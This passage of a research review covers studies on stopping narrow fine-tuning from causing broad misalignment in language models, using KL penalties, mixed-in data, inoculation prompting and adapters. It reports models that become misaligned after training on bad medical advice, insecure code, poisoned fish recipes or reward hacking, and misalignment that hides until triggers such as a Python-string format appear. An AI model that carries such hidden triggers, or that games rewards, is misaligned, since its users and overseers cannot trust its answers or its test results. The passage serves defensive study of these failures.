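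Azarbal and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but a score of zero looks more like the result of applying the new rule too broadly than of losing old knowledge. A model that had merely forgotten the old rule and guessed among three colours would be right about a third of the time. If it instead applied the new rule to "table" and "dog" as well, it would be wrong at every point, which is what they found. Emergent misalignment may work in a similar way, though a game with three colours is weak evidence for that.

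The researchers then tried to prevent the damage by mixing other examples into the training data. In the first version, they added 20 proxy examples, all for one trigger from another category, to the 180 examples of the new rule. The model gave the right colours for that trigger and for positive emotions, but it did not learn the rule behind the proxy examples and mostly failed on other triggers from the same category and on the remaining categories. If the extra trigger was "pizza", for example, the model could learn the right answers for "pizza" and still get "burger" wrong.

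Random strings were an exception. A single random string restored much of the lost accuracy on other random strings.

In the second version, the researchers used five triggers from one extra category, again with 20 points each. Accuracy within that category rose as they added triggers. With objects, foods, actions or animals, the improvement eventually spread to categories with no examples in the new training data. With negative emotions, the most resistant category, accuracy improved slowly even within the category, and the gains rarely spread.

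The five triggers supplied 100 of the 280 training examples, or about 36%. The main experiments capped proxy data at 25%, so the toy result does not show that such spreading would occur with that little proxy data.

### Two kinds of distance

The sycophancy experiment and the toy model involve different kinds of closeness, which is why their findings can seem to conflict. The sycophancy experiment, which used GCDs, suggests that proxy data should be close in meaning, while in the toy model, which used coloured points, the most distant category was the easiest to restore.

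In the sycophancy experiment, protection depended on how close the proxy data was to the area that needed it. Corrections about greatest common divisors (GCDs) protected against sycophancy on GCD questions, but corrections about capital cities did not.

The toy result concerns how close the proxy data is to what the new training changes. Negative emotions are close in meaning to positive ones, so the model may have trouble applying the new rule to "happy" and the old one to "sad". It can distinguish a random string from "happy" much more easily, and a few examples are enough for it to treat the two differently.

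GCD questions are difficult on both counts because training changes the same area that needs protection, so proxy data close to that area is also close to the task data. A developer will probably need the most alignment examples in the areas that most resemble the task data.

However, the evidence for the second kind of distance is weak, because random strings differed from the other categories in more than meaning. They don't look like words, and they had their own colour rule from the start, so the model had already learned to treat them separately. Either difference could explain why they recovered so quickly. A fairer test would also give an ordinary category, such as foods, its own colours.

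### Limitations

The bias in both datasets was easy to spot, and Azarbal and colleagues warn that subtler biases, or flaws in the data that a model can exploit, might pose different challenges. A developer unaware of such a flaw would also struggle to choose proxy data close to it.

They also say that they could test only a few of the many contexts in which a model might misgeneralize. They studied others but left them out of the post for brevity, so readers cannot check whether the KL penalty did as well there. They don't claim that the toy model captures the full complexity of the real problem.

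The results led the researchers to think that selective generalization is difficult, and that a trade-off could remain even with methods that use the alignment data better. One of their suggestions for future work is to learn several solutions to the task data and select one after training. The GCD data would suit this approach, since checking the user's answer and agreeing with it are two such solutions. To choose between them, though, the developer would need to test the model with a user whose answer is wrong.

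## Later tests of the KL penalty and mixed data, July 2025 to November 2026

Turner, Soligo and colleagues published the first independent check of the KL penalty in an Alignment Forum post in July 2025, the same month as the study. Azarbal and colleagues cited this work on medical advice in support of their result.

### A narrow solution that does not last

With no protection, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Turner and Soligo's team first tried to prevent the general misalignment by mixing in good advice from other fields. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment reached zero only when they diluted the bad advice 1:12, because by then the model hardly learned the task and gave bad medical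 advice less than 5% of the time.

The KL penalty did much better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. The researchers trained on the medical data and penalized the model for departing from the original chat model on the parallel examples. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. These parallel examples showed far more clearly what needed protecting than a few hundred HHH answers would, so the result is better evidence of how a KL penalty performs with closely matched data than with a small proxy set.

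Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers in ordinary tests, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the general tendency toward misalignment, but the penalty had kept it too weak to affect their answers. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not become broadly misaligned when their weights were scaled up in the same way.

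Even the properly narrow models became generally misaligned when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical examples than the narrow one, with a smaller change to the weights, and it lost less performance when the researchers added random noise. A developer who uses a KL penalty therefore has to keep it on during any further training on such data.

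Oddly, a generally misaligned model is better at giving bad medical advice than a model misaligned only on medical questions. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that this is because the narrow model has to recognize a medical question before it misbehaves, and cross-entropy penalizes occasional lapses heavily. In an invented example, a generally misaligned model always gives the harmful token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives it 0.6 in 19 cases out of 20, but mistakes the twentieth question for a non-medical one and gives it 0.001. The narrow model's average loss is higher, at 0.83, although it did better in 19 cases. A commenter doubted this explanation because models are very good at telling when a question is medical. The researchers had not yet tested the idea.

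### A KL penalty on the task data

In August 2025 Kaczér and colleagues studied the problem as it faces a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. They revised the study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and the figures below come from that version. They compute their KL penalty on the task data, so it hinders the model from learning the task as well as the side effects.

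They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets, in code, law, medicine and security. They also tested interleaving, which is another name for mixed fine-tuning, with benign examples equal to 5% of the task data. The medical results were as follows:

| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
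| No defence | 19.75% | 51.73% | 11.21% |
| KL penalty on task data | 1.58% | 35.77% | 0.54% |
| Constraint on hidden layers | 20.21% | 51.27% | 11.08% |
| Random benign examples | 4.42% | 52.00% | 13.33% |
| Selected benign examples | 1.48% | 52.35% | 10.62% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of about a point means little. The KL penalty and the selected examples protected general behaviour about equally well, but the KL penalty kept the model from learning nearly a third of the task. Changing the penalty's strength did not help. At three-tenths of the strength in the table, the model learned the task fully but gave misaligned answers to 10.25% of general questions. At three times the strength in the table, general misalignment vanished, but the misaligned medical answers that the task was meant to teach fell to 6.60%.

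The researchers also tested the penalty on harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings. If plus means times, for example, then 4 + 2 is 8. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of these problems, depending on the version, but with the KL penalty it never solved more than 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got none of the answers exactly right, compared with 41.60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.55% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would hinder real tasks.

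The failure on swapped operators doesn't apply directly to the 2025 method, because a penalty computed on HHH answers or capital-city corrections would not penalize a model for changing how it interprets a plus sign in the training problems.

The constraint on hidden layers had almost no effect at any of the five strengths tested. The first version of the study also included a test of Safe LoRA, which was ineffective, as Azarbal and colleagues had found.

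### Choosing the examples to mix in

The selected examples in the table came from a procedure based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. Perplexity rises with the average cross-entropy per token, so the researchers could work with the loss directly. They took an aligned model and several models that they had deliberately misaligned with other datasets. For each benign question and answer, they computed

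s = (average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

The small constant ε keeps answers with an unusually low loss in the denominator from dominating the ranking. If an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.5. If the misaligned models have a loss of 1.05, the score is only 0.05. The first answer is more useful because a model that drifts towards misalignment will have a higher loss on it, and training to reduce that loss will counteract the drift. The second has nearly the same loss under both kinds of model, so it does little to prevent the drift.

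Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, and training on them made the model's general answers less coherent. So the researchers dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

The quality of the data most likely explains why these results appear to contradict the 2025 finding that mixing in a little alignment data does not prevent misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues blamed their HHH answers for the poor result, and they too did better with a more varied safety dataset. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since 5% of 5,400 training examples is 270, about as many as Azarbal and colleagues had. How the examples were selected can't fully explain it either, because even random benign examples cut general misalignment by more than three quarters.

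The scoring cut-off may also have contributed. Kaczér and colleagues used 30 instead of 80, and merely mediocre answers would rarely score below 30. The models and medical datasets differed too.

The later study by Kaczér and colleagues undermines the general claim that a small amount of mixed-in data is not enough. It does not test the narrower finding that a KL penalty gets more out of a weak dataset than mixing does, because they did not compute their penalty on the same benign examples that they interleaved.

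They ran something close to the experiment that a commenter had wanted in 2025, in which the original model writes the answers. In the medical case, mixing in 5% of such data left 4.50% of general answers misaligned, almost the same as with random examples from the dataset. Incoherent answers fell from 13.33% to 9.17%. Using the model's own answers seems to have helped coherence more than alignment.

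The advantage of selected data was less clear in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Training on the medical data without a defence caused 35.42% general misalignment. Adding selected examples equal to 5% of the task data reduced this to 7.89%, compared with 11.33% for random examples, but on the legal and security datasets the selected examples did slightly worse than random ones. The KL penalty did better than both after medical training, with 2.50% general misalignment, but the model again lost much of its task performance. Raising the selected examples to 50% of the task data reduced general misalignment to 0.42% with little loss of task performance, but the proxy dataset was then no longer small.

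### When the wanted trait has to spread

Inoculation prompting needs no alignment data. In October 2025 Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant, then removed the prompt after training. Because the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to become bad in general. Dubiński and colleagues recount that this reduced misalignment on standard questions, but that system prompts related to insecure code could still bring it out. In the medical tests by Kaczér and colleagues, inoculation prompting only halved general misalignment in the 7B model, to 9.75%, but reduced it to 5.79% in the 32B model.

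In June 2026 *Inoculation Adapters* introduced a variant of inoculation prompting that replaces the prompt with a LoRA adapter trained to show the unwanted trait. The researchers freeze this adapter while a second one learns the task, then discard the first. They compared the method with four existing ones: a KL penalty modelled on the 2025 study, inoculation prompting, preventative steering (which pushes the model's activations towards the unwanted trait during training), and concept ablation (which removes directions associated with that trait).

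Each of the nine setups paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, and both were meant to be able to generalize. In one setup, the training data contained reckless extreme-sports advice written in French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment. Other wanted traits included writing in capitals and citing academic sources. The researchers scaled each trait from 0 to 1 and subtracted the unwanted score from the wanted one, so a model scores 0 if it learns neither trait or learns both fully.

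For the KL penalty, they usually used 1,000 neutral examples from a general instruction dataset, about 20% the size of the task data. They tried three penalty strengths and kept the best one in each setup. The KL penalty still did worst overall of the four existing methods. Results varied greatly between setups and the confidence intervals were wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

The paper also gives a reason to distrust earlier successes of the KL penalty. If the wanted trait is narrow, such as giving bad advice only about medicine, and the unwanted trait is a broader version of it, any method that limits all generalization will look good because it keeps the medical behaviour and blocks the rest. Such a method doesn't distinguish good generalization from bad. The researchers argue that developers rarely want to limit all generalization, since they usually hope that what a model learns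 will carry over to new situations.

The objection applies fully to the medical experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, in which a model that changed only its medical answers would get a perfect score. It applies equally to the experiments by Turner and Soligo's team and to Kaczér and colleagues' tests of harmful medical advice.

This criticism applies less to the sycophancy experiment, where the wanted skill was also meant to spread to mod operations. The KL penalty looked promising there, although a method that confined learning to the exact task would have lost some of that improvement. However, the results were noisy, and the merged capability axis could hide such a loss. The most repeatable evidence for the KL penalty therefore comes from the kind of test that favours it most.

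The nine setups in *Inoculation Adapters* may be unusually unfavorable to the KL penalty. Their neutral examples show neither trait, so a model that has learned to answer everything in French is penalized on nearly all of them. A model can get better at arithmetic without changing its answers about capital cities, so the penalty should interfere less with learning a skill like that than with learning a new language or style that has to appear everywhere. Few of the wanted traits in the comparison are skills, so it doesn't establish how well the penalty would work in ordinary maths or programming training.

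### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Most of these studies measured success with general questions unlike the training data. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that such tests can miss a lot of misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat data, in which GPT-4.1 had written the answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. This is further evidence that mixing can look very effective when the added answers are good.

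They then asked the same questions but used a system prompt to tell the model to reply as a Python string. A model trained on 20% insecure code now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and one trained on 90% gave them 25.0% of the time. The system prompt contained no request for harmful behaviour, but the format resembled the training data enough to trigger misaligned answers.

The subject of a conversation can also act as a cue for misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the cue is present, such a model can show the same broad misalignment as one trained without any defence, not just give dangerous answers about fish.

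Later training on HHH data left much less misalignment. After 10,000 examples, the rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. Inoculation prompting did worse, and inoculated models could become misaligned under innocent system prompts, such as one that called the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI". In a separate test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when it was given the inoculation prompt again. The rate fell to 11.6% when the model had written its own training answers, and under other related prompts the misalignment disappeared.

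Dubiński and colleagues did not test the KL penalty because, they say, developers do not commonly use it in production. They class Kaczér and colleagues' use of selected examples as a form of data mixing, so that method may have the same weakness despite its good scores. *Inoculation Adapters* reports searches for hidden triggers after inoculation prompting, preventative steering and concept ablation, but not after training with a KL penalty.

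A KL penalty may also hide misalignment, because it constrains the model only on the prompts in the alignment data, which may not cover coding templates or medical settings. The weakly penalized models of July 2025 showed misalignment when researchers scaled up their weights, so a model that shows none on a test can still have a broad tendency toward it. A direct test would be to train a model on bad medical advice with the penalty, then ask it about money or politics in a conversation set in a hospital. Harmful answers on those subjects would go beyond the task it was trained on.

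In November 2026, a team including Clarke and Cloud, two of the researchers from the 2025 study, found a further problem with mixing. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding clean data can create a hidden trigger that the harmful data alone would not have created. The team fine-tuned a small model on examples of reward hacking that all carried an inoculation prompt. When tested with that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When the team diluted the same kind of examples with clean ones until only 20% were harmful, the rate rose to 16%. Dilution did not change the rate when the model was tested with an ordinary assistant prompt.

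Their explanation is that the task and the prompt always appear together in the harmful examples, so a model trained only on those examples tends to connect the bad behaviour with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the prompt rule out that connection, so the model connects the behaviour with the prompt instead. The accompanying paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), reports that clean data of the same kind can have this effect, but unrelated instruction data alone does not.

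The 2025 experiments suggested that a developer needs alignment examples close to the task. But if the harmful examples share a feature that the alignment examples lack, close alignment examples may also teach the model when to misbehave. A developer would have to look for such features in the combined dataset, because each part may look fine on its own.
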